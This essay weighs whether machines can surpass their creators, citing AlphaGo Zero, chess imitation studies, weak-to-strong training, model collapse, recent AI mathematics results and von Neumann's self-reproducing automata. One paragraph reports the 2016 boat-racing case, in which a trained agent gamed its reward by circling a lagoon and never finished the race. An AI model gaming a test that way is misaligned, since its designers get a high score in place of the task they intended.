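After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better but lost to the self-taught one. At Go, AlphaGo Zero exceeded everyone who built it and humanity's accumulated knowledge of the game.

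Bigelow and Wiesner's objection needs a slightly different answer here. A harvest brings in information from outside the program, but the winner of a game of Go follows from the moves and the rules, and the designers had typed in the rules. The improvement comes from computation, not new information, as it did with the noughts-and-crosses table.

Go is also unusually convenient, because the program can easily play millions of games and the rules decide every result without error. Most work that people do can't be checked this way, but a proof checker gives mathematicians a similar test, and some of the most notable recent results come from mathematics.

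### How an imitator can pass the people it imitates

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) contrasts AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that also learned chess, with the Maia models, which were trained to play like people, "with all of our tendencies and biases". Language models also begin by imitating people, and it seems natural that an imitator could at best equal the people it copies.

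A vote shows why this need not be so. Suppose that eleven advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k advisers from eleven. It comes to about 0.75, so the majority does better than any of its members. With 101 such advisers, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

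Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model that imitates many players could benefit in the same way. They took about a billion games from the chess website Lichess and removed those with players above a certain rating. They then trained models, called ChessFormers, to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without showing them a board or giving them the rules.

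The important setting was the temperature, which controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigned to it. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose 40 of every 100 players find the best move in a position and the other 60 are split equally among six blunders. A perfect imitator plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but almost every time near temperature 0, because only 10 players choose each blunder.

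Zhang and colleagues proved that the temperature must be lowered for an imitator to outperform the best player in their basic setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays like a player drawn at random from the group, so its expected result is the group's average, which can't exceed the best player's.

The experiments supported this. A ChessFormer trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, and one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 reached a similar level. On a standard chess-rating scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should win about 95 per cent of the game points. The improvement came mainly from a few critical positions in each game. Across all positions, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance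 of winning by only about two percentage points, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent.

A third ChessFormer, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger players make less varied mistakes, and they found that the moves in this group's games were less diverse. They rated the models through games against a chess engine, so the comparison with human players depends on how well they calibrated the engine. A rating of 1500 is typical of an ordinary club player, and they write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

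Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, asked what else a model could gain by imitating a group. They invented a world of people and places so that the model could not already know the facts, then generated texts by simulated experts who differed in their knowledge and false beliefs. When 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

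A model can also benefit when the experts it imitates specialise. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's. On an equal mixture of questions, each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 90 per cent of the text on his or her own subject, a perfect imitator is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent of the time. If both write equally on everything, the imitator is right only 60 per cent of the time. Abreu and colleagues proved more generally that an imitator of two experts can beat both only if each tends to be over-represented on the questions that he or she answers better. Their models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough specialists who mostly kept to their subjects.

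The hardest questions required one fact from each of two fields, so no single expert could answer them, as in the example of two papers when nobody has read both. A model that had to answer at once got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording the training texts raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60 per cent right. The training texts therefore contained the link, but the model often failed to use it. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

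The 2026 chess study keeps every parameter of a Maia model fixed, changes only the input that sets its skill level, and finds that higher levels make more use of the network's deeper layers. The study does not test whether the model can beat the players it imitates, but it suggests that one imitator can contain many levels of play, so its usual performance may be a poor measure of its best.

### Strong students of weak teachers

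A model can also outperform a single weak teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, trained much more capable models on labels produced by small ones. The labels contained many mistakes, but the students consistently did better than their teachers. With a training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level teacher and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

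Suppose a teacher labels numbers above 50 as large but mislabels one number in ten at random. A student who can only draw one dividing line will put it near 50, because no line can reproduce the random mistakes. The student will then be right almost every time, while the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time. But if the teacher believes that large numbers begin at 60, the student will learn 60. A student limited to simple rules therefore tends to learn a teacher's consistent mistakes but not the random ones.

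According to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), the student's gain comes from correcting some of the wrong labels and extending what it has learned to kinds of examples that the labels did not cover.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives some of the limits mathematically. Under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that copied every label perfectly would gain nothing. The paper also finds that the teacher's quality limits the student, and that too much training makes the student reproduce the teacher's errors.

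These experiments show that the person or model directing the last stage of training can be less capable than the resulting model. They do not show that ability can arise from the teacher's mistakes, because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from human text before it was trained on the labels. For these tasks, the results refute the claim that machines cannot exceed their creators if the creator is the engineering team, but not if it is the civilisation that wrote the text.

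### When the signal is wrong or missing

The advisers' majority did well because their mistakes were independent. If they instead shared a misconception that made them all wrong on a quarter of the questions, and each was right 80 per cent of the time on the rest, each would still be right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority of eleven would be right about 74 per cent of the time, almost as often as before, but adding a million more advisers could not raise that above 75 per cent. An imitator has the same problem with errors that are common throughout its sources, because the most probable answer is then wrong.

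Generate-and-test can correct an error that many people share, because a losing move loses however many people recommend it, but only if the test is right. If the test in the twenty-digit puzzle counted the seventh digit the wrong way round, the program would still finish within 21 evaluations, but its answer would have the wrong seventh digit. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a real case in 2016. They had rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race quickly. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet scored about 20 per cent more than human players, so it exceeded people at the task the test measured but not at the one its designers intended.

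Training with no outside signal is worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each later model on the output of the one before (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*). By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When models are trained on other models' output, rare things disappear first. A word that makes up one in every thousand words of a text has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a 1,000-word sample. A model that learned its vocabulary from a sample without the word would never produce it, and neither would any model trained only on that model's output. Low-temperature sampling speeds up this loss because it improves a model's answers by dropping the less common ones. This helps when those answers are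 mistakes, but it also removes good ideas that only a few people have had.

Later work found that collapse depends on how people handle the data. Shumailov and colleagues had mostly replaced the old data with each generation's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead added the output to the original human data, and the degradation stopped growing. In a simple linear case, the errors add up at most like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Adding to the original data prevents collapse but does not improve the models. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that models could benefit from generated data if a verifier, even an imperfect one, selected the better examples.

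AlphaGo Zero also trained only on data it had produced itself, but it improved for three days because search and the results of real games corrected its play in every round. A language model that trains on its own unfiltered text generates candidates, as Ashby's machine does, but doesn't test them.

### Whether engineers need a model of intelligence

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that engineers can build only what they can model mathematically. The human mind, they say, belongs to a complex system, in which a vast number of parts affect one another and the relations between them keep changing. No known mathematics can model such systems well enough to predict them. They conclude that nobody can engineer a machine with general intelligence of the human kind, whether by machine learning or any other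 method. They do not deny that machines beat people at particular tasks, so their claim concerns exceeding people at most intellectual tasks.

Training does not require such a model. DeepMind's engineers had no theory of strong Go and could not have written down the parameters that produced it. They needed a learning rule and a test. Farmers likewise bred heavier cattle for centuries before anyone understood genetics. A machine can also outperform the human mind without emulating it, contrary to what the argument assumes. AlphaGo Zero came to play better than people partly because it was not copying them.

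Landgrebe and Smith have a good answer to part of this. A trained network is itself a mathematical model fitted to a sample, and it is reliable only when new cases resemble that sample. The rules of Go never change, but conversations, markets and wars do, so a sample of past cases may be little help in predicting the next one. But this argument is about how well learning works when conditions change, and no longer depends on whether the engineers understand the mind. People also have only past experience to go on in a changing world, and a machine that keeps receiving test signals can keep correcting itself.

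How much a machine can learn that its designer does not know depends on how quickly it gets feedback and how accurate that feedback is. A game of Go is over within hours and has an undisputed winner. A government that follows a machine's economic advice may wait ten years for the result, and economists may still disagree about whether the advice was good.

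## What machines have done that their makers could not

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games, becoming the first machine to defeat a reigning world chess champion in a match. Chess gives feedback as quick and clear as Go does, but Deep Blue learned very little for itself.

### Deep Blue and its designers

Deep Blue's main engineers were Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane. Like the noughts-and-crosses program, Deep Blue worked through moves and replies. Chess has far too many positions to follow every line to the end, so it stopped partway and scored the positions it had reached, using about 8,000 features of the board. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped the engineers adjust the scoring, and special chips let the machine examine up to 200 million positions a second.

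None of the engineers could have given Kasparov a serious game. Campbell, a competitive player, was close to master strength at his best. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points in six games against Kasparov, whose rating was about 2800. Over the same number of games, a master rated 2200 would expect to score about 0.2 points against him, and Benjamin, rated roughly 2600, would expect about 1.4.

Six games are too few to show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, who had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Kasparov also suspected human help in the second game, and IBM later published the machine's logs. But Deep Blue was better at chess than everyone on the team that built it, including the grandmaster, by a margin too wide for chance to explain. It relied mostly on chess knowledge that people had put in by hand.

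### Mathematics problems with known answers

Beating experts in their own profession is stronger evidence than winning a game, and the best 2026 evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote its problems to be difficult even for specialists, each with an answer that a program can check.

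When Epoch launched Tier 4, a set of 50 maths problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98 per cent). It then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

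The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch's June 2026 correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems, and a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But even if 42 per cent of the original problems had been unscorable, a 5 per cent result would have risen only to about 9 per cent on the rest. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, so its own model's score warrants some caution.

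The 43 problems come from so many specialised fields that few if any mathematicians could solve them all. The result therefore supports the claim that a machine can exceed any individual at this task. It does not support the claim that a machine can exceed the civilisation that produced the problems, because somebody already knew the answer to each one. Evidence for that claim would have to come from problems that nobody has solved.

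### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark built from 68 conjectures that Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty. All were open in August 2026. Bloom chose only problems whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

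A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the models have no internet access, only software tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

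According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems under these rules. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Epoch also gave the same version of Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and keeps these separate from the official score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. Reaching those five took over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The three extra solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so Astra would have missed them on a stricter budget. It tried most of the other conjectures two to five times each, without success.

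The proofs are about as certain as mathematical proofs can be, provided that the Lean statements match the original problems. Google DeepMind's library of formalised conjectures supplied 50 of the statements. Epoch used AI to write the rest, and Bloom reviewed them. The benchmark may also understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

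By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Epoch AI counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but notes that a single release by OpenAI solved many of them at once.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result for roughly 9 per cent of them and a claimed full solution for about 6 per cent.

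OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American as reporting that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs.

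The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) lists a claimed proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, among the findings that stunned leading mathematicians. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

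Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent of the main results. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. The results without such proofs depend on human readers, who sometimes struggle. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage.

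A Lean proof can also leave doubt about the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

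OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space is needed to turn an infinitely thin needle in any number of dimensions. The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-trusted assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, are in the group examining the disproof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group does not regard its participation as certification. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI has not published this proof, so nobody outside a small committee can assess it.

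The October release counts against the designer-limit claim even if some of its papers are wrong. About 156 of the 372 main results have complete Lean proofs. If half of those proved something other than the original problem, the model would still have answered dozens of open questions, in whole or in part. That would exceed what the civilisation knew about mathematics before it had the machine.

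### Where current systems still fall short

Even in mathematics, which suits machines for the same reason Go does, Astra failed to solve 66 of Epoch's 68 conjectures within the budget. The model behind the October release produced nothing that OpenAI published for about nine in ten of the problems it tried. Even specialists found some of its papers unreadable, which matters because explaining a proof is part of a mathematician's work.

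In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Another AI model did better at software engineering, which shows that Astra's ability is uneven but not that people also outperformed it. Similarly, OpenAI's claim that Astra is "state-of-the-art" in software engineering, science and professional work doesn't show that it outperforms people, because the phrase normally compares a model with other models.

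ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people more directly. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out what to do, and people have solved all of them. Astra's score depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 per cent, which the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed in September 2026 for a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Foundation's standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike.

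These failures matter mainly for the claim that machines exceed their creators at most intellectual tasks. That claim is plausible if the creator is one engineer, because few engineers know much about medicine, law and number theory. The evidence does not yet establish it for the whole team, which includes specialists and can work together on a project for years. Test results also come disproportionately from work that is easy to mark. The further claim that machines exceed the team at designing successors depends on how much of AI research the models can do.

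### Whether the machine is only faster

A defender of the designer-limit claim can say that a person with more time could do everything these machines did. Deep Blue's calculation, for example, consisted of simple steps. At its top speed, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in about three minutes, the time a player has for each move at normal tournament speed. Someone who scored one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to do the same for a single move.

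A machine's speed is only a convenience if a person could also finish the task in the time available. An engineer can check a calculator's multiplication by hand in a few minutes, so the calculator mostly saves effort. But nobody can spend 1,100 years on a chess move, so in chess, at least, being able to do something includes being able to do it quickly enough.

Kevin Kelly makes a related point in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argues that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, and that in reality time can make a life-or-death difference. Kelly uses this to argue that a mind in silicon would not think like a human one. But it also means that two systems that could eventually reach the same answers may have very different abilities, which undermines the objection from speed.

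Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open in mathematics for nearly 90 years, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Those hours understate the effort, because a large swarm of agents did the work. Leech and colleagues mention swarms of 10,000 agents. If 10,000 had worked for all 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of a person's working time. Mathematicians might also have solved the problem with that much concentrated effort.

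Some open problems have had very little attention, and solving one that nobody has tried is weak evidence that a machine exceeds anyone. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Bloom's selection is better evidence because he chose the problems for their apparent difficulty, although he is only one judge.

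### Who deserves the credit

Another objection is that the achievement belongs to the people who built the machine or whose work it learned from. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

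This is partly a dispute about credit, but what Claude did also depends on what the group had told it. If the group gave Claude the central finding and Claude repeated it, the result is no evidence that a machine went beyond its sources. If Claude drew a conclusion the group had not reached, the result is some evidence, even if the group deserves most of the credit. To find out which happened, someone would have to compare what the group shared with what Claude produced.

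Mathematics has a similar dispute. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied it. Epoch's benchmark is much less open to this kind of allegation. Nobody knew how to settle its 68 conjectures in August 2026, and the models worked without internet access, so nobody could have given them the answers.

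The models still relied on ideas from thousands of human papers, but so does every mathematician, and Turing's reply about the pupil applies to both. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane deserve great credit because they made Deep Blue's win possible, but the designer-limit claim is about ability, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov.

### Whether there is a scale to exceed

Kelly mainly objects that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Squirrels remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody considers squirrels smarter than people. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions but thinks no single machine will do everything better than people.

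This objection does not affect results for single tasks. Chess has its own scale, and Deep Blue was far above its designers on it. The objection applies to overall comparisons. Suppose a machine scores 9, 9 and 2 on three tasks, and a person scores 5, 5 and 6. The machine is better at most of the tasks. But the scores don't determine how much each task should count, and if the third counts for more than half of the total, the person has the higher weighted score.

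A machine that is better than its creators at every task on the list exceeds them overall, however the tasks are weighted, so no single scale is needed to compare them. One that scored 9, 9 and 7, for example, would be ahead of this person under any weighting. Kelly thinks no machine will be better at everything, because engineers always have to make trade-offs and a general-purpose device cannot outperform specialised ones.

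His argument is reasonable when resources are fixed, but a larger machine can be better than a smaller one in every respect. A laptop, for example, is better at arithmetic than a pocket calculator and can also play chess. A general machine can also be worse than the best specialised machine at each task and still be better than any person. Astra leads in mathematics but not in software engineering, which fits Kelly's picture of uneven ability. But the unevenness won't necessarily last just because intelligence has many dimensions. Whether it does is an empirical question.

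Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum of intelligence. There is now plenty in chess and Go, which programs play much better than any person ever has. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much better than people a machine could be at tasks without a clear winner, such as governing a country or raising a child.

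## How a machine can build a machine more complicated than itself

The machines described so far outperform people at particular tasks, but none of them builds other machines. If a machine can only build machines simpler than itself, each generation will be simpler than the last. John von Neumann asked in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* whether this version of the designer-limit claim is true. He gave the lecture in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium on brain and behaviour in Pasadena.

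If machine A can produce machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B in some form, as well as equipment to read the description and build B. A therefore seems to have everything B has and more, so each machine should be less complicated than the one that built it.

Von Neumann found it plausible that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks assembled after von Neumann's death from lectures of 1949 and an unfinished manuscript, adds the example of a machine tool, which is more complicated than the parts it makes. But von Neumann pointed out that living things plainly contradict this idea. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

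He used "complication" to mean how involved an object's operations are, not how involved the object is. A scrapheap of a million pieces has very little complication in this sense. He had no way to measure complication, so he used the crudest possible standard, the number of parts.

### The construction

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of elementary part. Some parts carry signals, some are rigid girders, and others weld, cut or contract like a muscle. He admitted that taking such parts for granted left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. Choosing the parts also takes common sense, because if each part could already do what a whole organism does, there would be nothing left to explain.

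His main idea came from Turing's universal computer, which can imitate even a machine twice its size if it has a description of that machine on its tape. Von Neumann wanted a machine whose output was other machines, and he put it together as follows:

1. A is a universal constructor. It takes an instruction I, which describes some machine, and builds that machine from the floating parts.
2. B is a copier. It takes any instruction and makes another one exactly like it.
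3. C is a controller. It first makes A build the machine that I describes. It then makes B copy I, puts the copy into the new machine, and cuts the new machine loose.
4. D is the combination of A, B and C.
5. I(D) is an instruction that describes D. Putting I(D) into D gives the machine E.

When E starts, A reads I(D) and builds a new D. B then copies I(D), and C puts the copy into the new D. The new D now contains I(D), so it is another E. None of A, B and C can reproduce itself, but the combination can.

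Machine A can build machines larger than itself because a larger product needs a longer instruction. The instruction is made of the same elementary parts as everything else, so a large object has to go in before a large one can come out. The copier works on the same principle, much as a photocopier needs no more parts to copy a thousand-page book than a one-page letter.

A defender of the designer-limit claim can fairly say that nothing has yet been gained, and von Neumann made the same point to his audience in Illinois. Machine A can build another machine only when somebody supplies a complete description of it, and on any reasonable view the description is as complex as the machine. E shows only that complication need not fall when one machine builds another.

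### Why the description does not have to contain itself

To reproduce, E needs a description of itself. But the description is part of E, so a complete one would seem to have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

The problem is easy to see in a later version of the theory, in which machines are patterns on an endless grid of square cells. Von Neumann's code for describing a rectangular machine used at least two cells for every cell of the machine, plus twelve. A machine of 10 by 10 cells would need a description at least 212 cells long, which could not fit inside the machine's 100 cells.

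E avoids the circle because I(D) describes only D. Von Neumann stressed that D is complete before anyone writes I(D), and that adding I(D) does not change D. E uses the same instruction in two ways. A follows it, and B copies it into the new machine without regard to its meaning, so A does not have to build the instruction from a description.

An English sentence can do the same thing. One example is *Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole sentence again, although no part of the sentence describes the whole. The words outside the quotation marks act as the machine, and those inside act as its instruction.

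Von Neumann's machine works from instructions instead of examining itself and copying what it finds, because examining a working part means sending signals into it, and the signals may set it off and change what the machine is trying to copy. An instruction does not change while B reads it. Von Neumann also suspected that a machine able to work out its own description from scratch would run into logical paradoxes. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, draw another reason from his work: a machine can read along a chain without dismantling it but cannot inspect the inside of a solid object that way.

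Cells solve the problem in much the same way. They translate their DNA into proteins and copy it separately for their offspring. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He also noted that a gene, unlike the instruction, probably contains only cues and not a complete description.

### How a change is passed on

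Von Neumann next replaced I(D) with I(D+F), which describes D and any other machine F. The machine that carries this instruction reproduces itself and builds F.

Suppose F is an arm for gathering parts, and the instruction specifies five girders for it. An accident then changes the five to six. The next machine has a six-girder arm, so it has more parts than the machine that built it, although nobody designed the addition. Its descendants also have the longer arm, because B copies the altered instruction. They all still reproduce, because the accident did not affect the description of D.

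The parent contained a complete description of its offspring, so the premise that A must contain a description of B still holds. But the argument also requires that the description contain only what the parent already was or what its designer had put there. That is false here, because an accident added a sixth girder to the parent's instruction that the parent's own arm did not have.

Changes elsewhere usually do harm. If the controller breaks, the machine may fail to start the copier at the right time. If an accident alters the description of A, B or C, the next machine has a faulty constructor, copier or controller, and von Neumann told his Illinois audience that such a machine would be sterile. Damage to the machine's own arm would not be passed on, because the offspring's arm is built from the instruction.

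McMullin and colleagues dispute the claim about sterility. In Tierra, a system in which small computer programs reproduce in a shared memory, they wrote a program that built its offspring by decoding a description with a lookup table. The description included the table. Some descendants had altered tables and still produced accurate copies of themselves. When the researchers put the description from one of these descendants into the original program, it could not recreate the descendant, which confirmed that the decoding had changed.

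They call the result very preliminary and do not think these particular changes mattered for evolution. The result is still important because if every change to the constructor were fatal, descendants could improve their arms but never the way they build things. A change to the decoding can alter which new machines a single accidental change can produce.

### The threshold and what von Neumann proved

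Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build something more complicated. In the Illinois lectures he guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, given parts as simple as his, but said he had no good estimate. He thought that above this level the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself.

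Von Neumann's construction supports some of these claims much better than others. His 1948 lecture only outlined an argument. In his unfinished manuscript of 1952–53, he set out to prove it in detail for the grid, where each cell is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Burks found many errors in the design, all of which could be corrected, and completed it.

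Von Neumann's manuscript begins with five questions. The first four are whether a class of machines can carry out any logical operation, whether one machine can build another, whether one machine can build every other, and whether a machine can build a copy of itself. Turing had answered the first, and von Neumann promised to answer yes to the next three. The fifth is whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler types to more complicated and more efficient ones. He offered only "a few remarks" on this question. He thought it needed a clearer definition of efficiency, and suggested that machines competing for room on the grid might undergo something like natural selection.

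The completed work proves that a machine can reproduce itself and pass on changes, which refutes the claim that a machine's products must be simpler than the machine. Von Neumann did not prove that complexity would keep growing, and his threshold is a conjecture based on a few examples.

### Self-reproduction or the growth of complexity

Burks and many later readers took self-reproduction to be the main result. That reading requires a way to exclude trivial cases, such as Burks's example of a grid on which any cell next to a 1 becomes a 1, so that a single 1 "reproduces" across the whole grid. McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* traces the attempts to find a rule that excludes such cases.

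Burks required the reproducing machine to be a universal computer as well. In 1973, Gabor Herman met this requirement with cells simpler than von Neumann's that spread like crystals, each carrying the working head of a universal computer. In 1984, Christopher Langton proposed instead that a machine must both decode and copy its description. He built a small loop that does both, but McMullin considers it clearly trivial too.

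McMullin argues that von Neumann's real problem was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves in a general and open-ended way, and that others were trying to answer the wrong question. A solution would be a family of machines, ranging from simple to very complex, in which a series of small changes to the machines' descriptions can lead from any member to any other. Every member should also reproduce, because reproduction is necessary, though not sufficient, for natural selection.

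Von Neumann's design supplies such a family. Its members share the same A, B and C, and differ only in F. Since A can build anything that has a description, F can be as complicated as anyone likes. A series of small changes can turn one description into another, and the machines along the way can all reproduce as long as the description of D stays intact.

The 1948 lecture supports McMullin's reading, because von Neumann introduced self-reproduction only after asking whether a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds. In his Illinois lectures, he said that nobody regards a growing crystal as reproducing itself, and suggested that real self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations. Rocha (2025) reads the lectures the same way in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. The manuscript fits this reading less well, since nearly all of it is about making one machine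 reproduce. But von Neumann stopped work on it before he reached evolution, so it is weak evidence of which problem he cared about most.

### A working machine and why it breaks easily

Nobody ran a complete machine of this kind until 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) describes the one that Umberto Pesavento, its author, and Renato Nobili built on a simulated grid. They added three states to von Neumann's 29, mainly so that signals could cross, and this made the machine much smaller. Pesavento calls it the first working universal constructor.

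The machine reads a tape of zeros and ones and extends an arm into an empty part of the grid. In Pesavento's online example, the process took 449,127 steps. The machine used about 280,000 of them to measure and copy the tape, and about 127,000 to build and start the new pattern.

Pesavento considers such machines poor models of living things because they are rigidly deterministic and cannot tolerate faults. For example, his machine reads most of its tape in groups of five digits. The group 11001 moves the arm right, while 11011 marks the end of a section and switches the machine to its next phase. Changing one digit can therefore turn a movement command into a false end mark, and the machine then carries out the wrong operations on the rest of the tape.

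Collisions are just as dangerous. Von Neumann's machines need an inactive area to build in, and he warned that contact with other active machines could cause unforeseeable malfunctions. A machine that tried to build its second offspring where it had built its first would at best destroy the first. Competition for space, which is supposed to drive natural selection, would probably destroy both winners and losers on this grid. Such a lineage could not evolve far, because almost every accident would end it.

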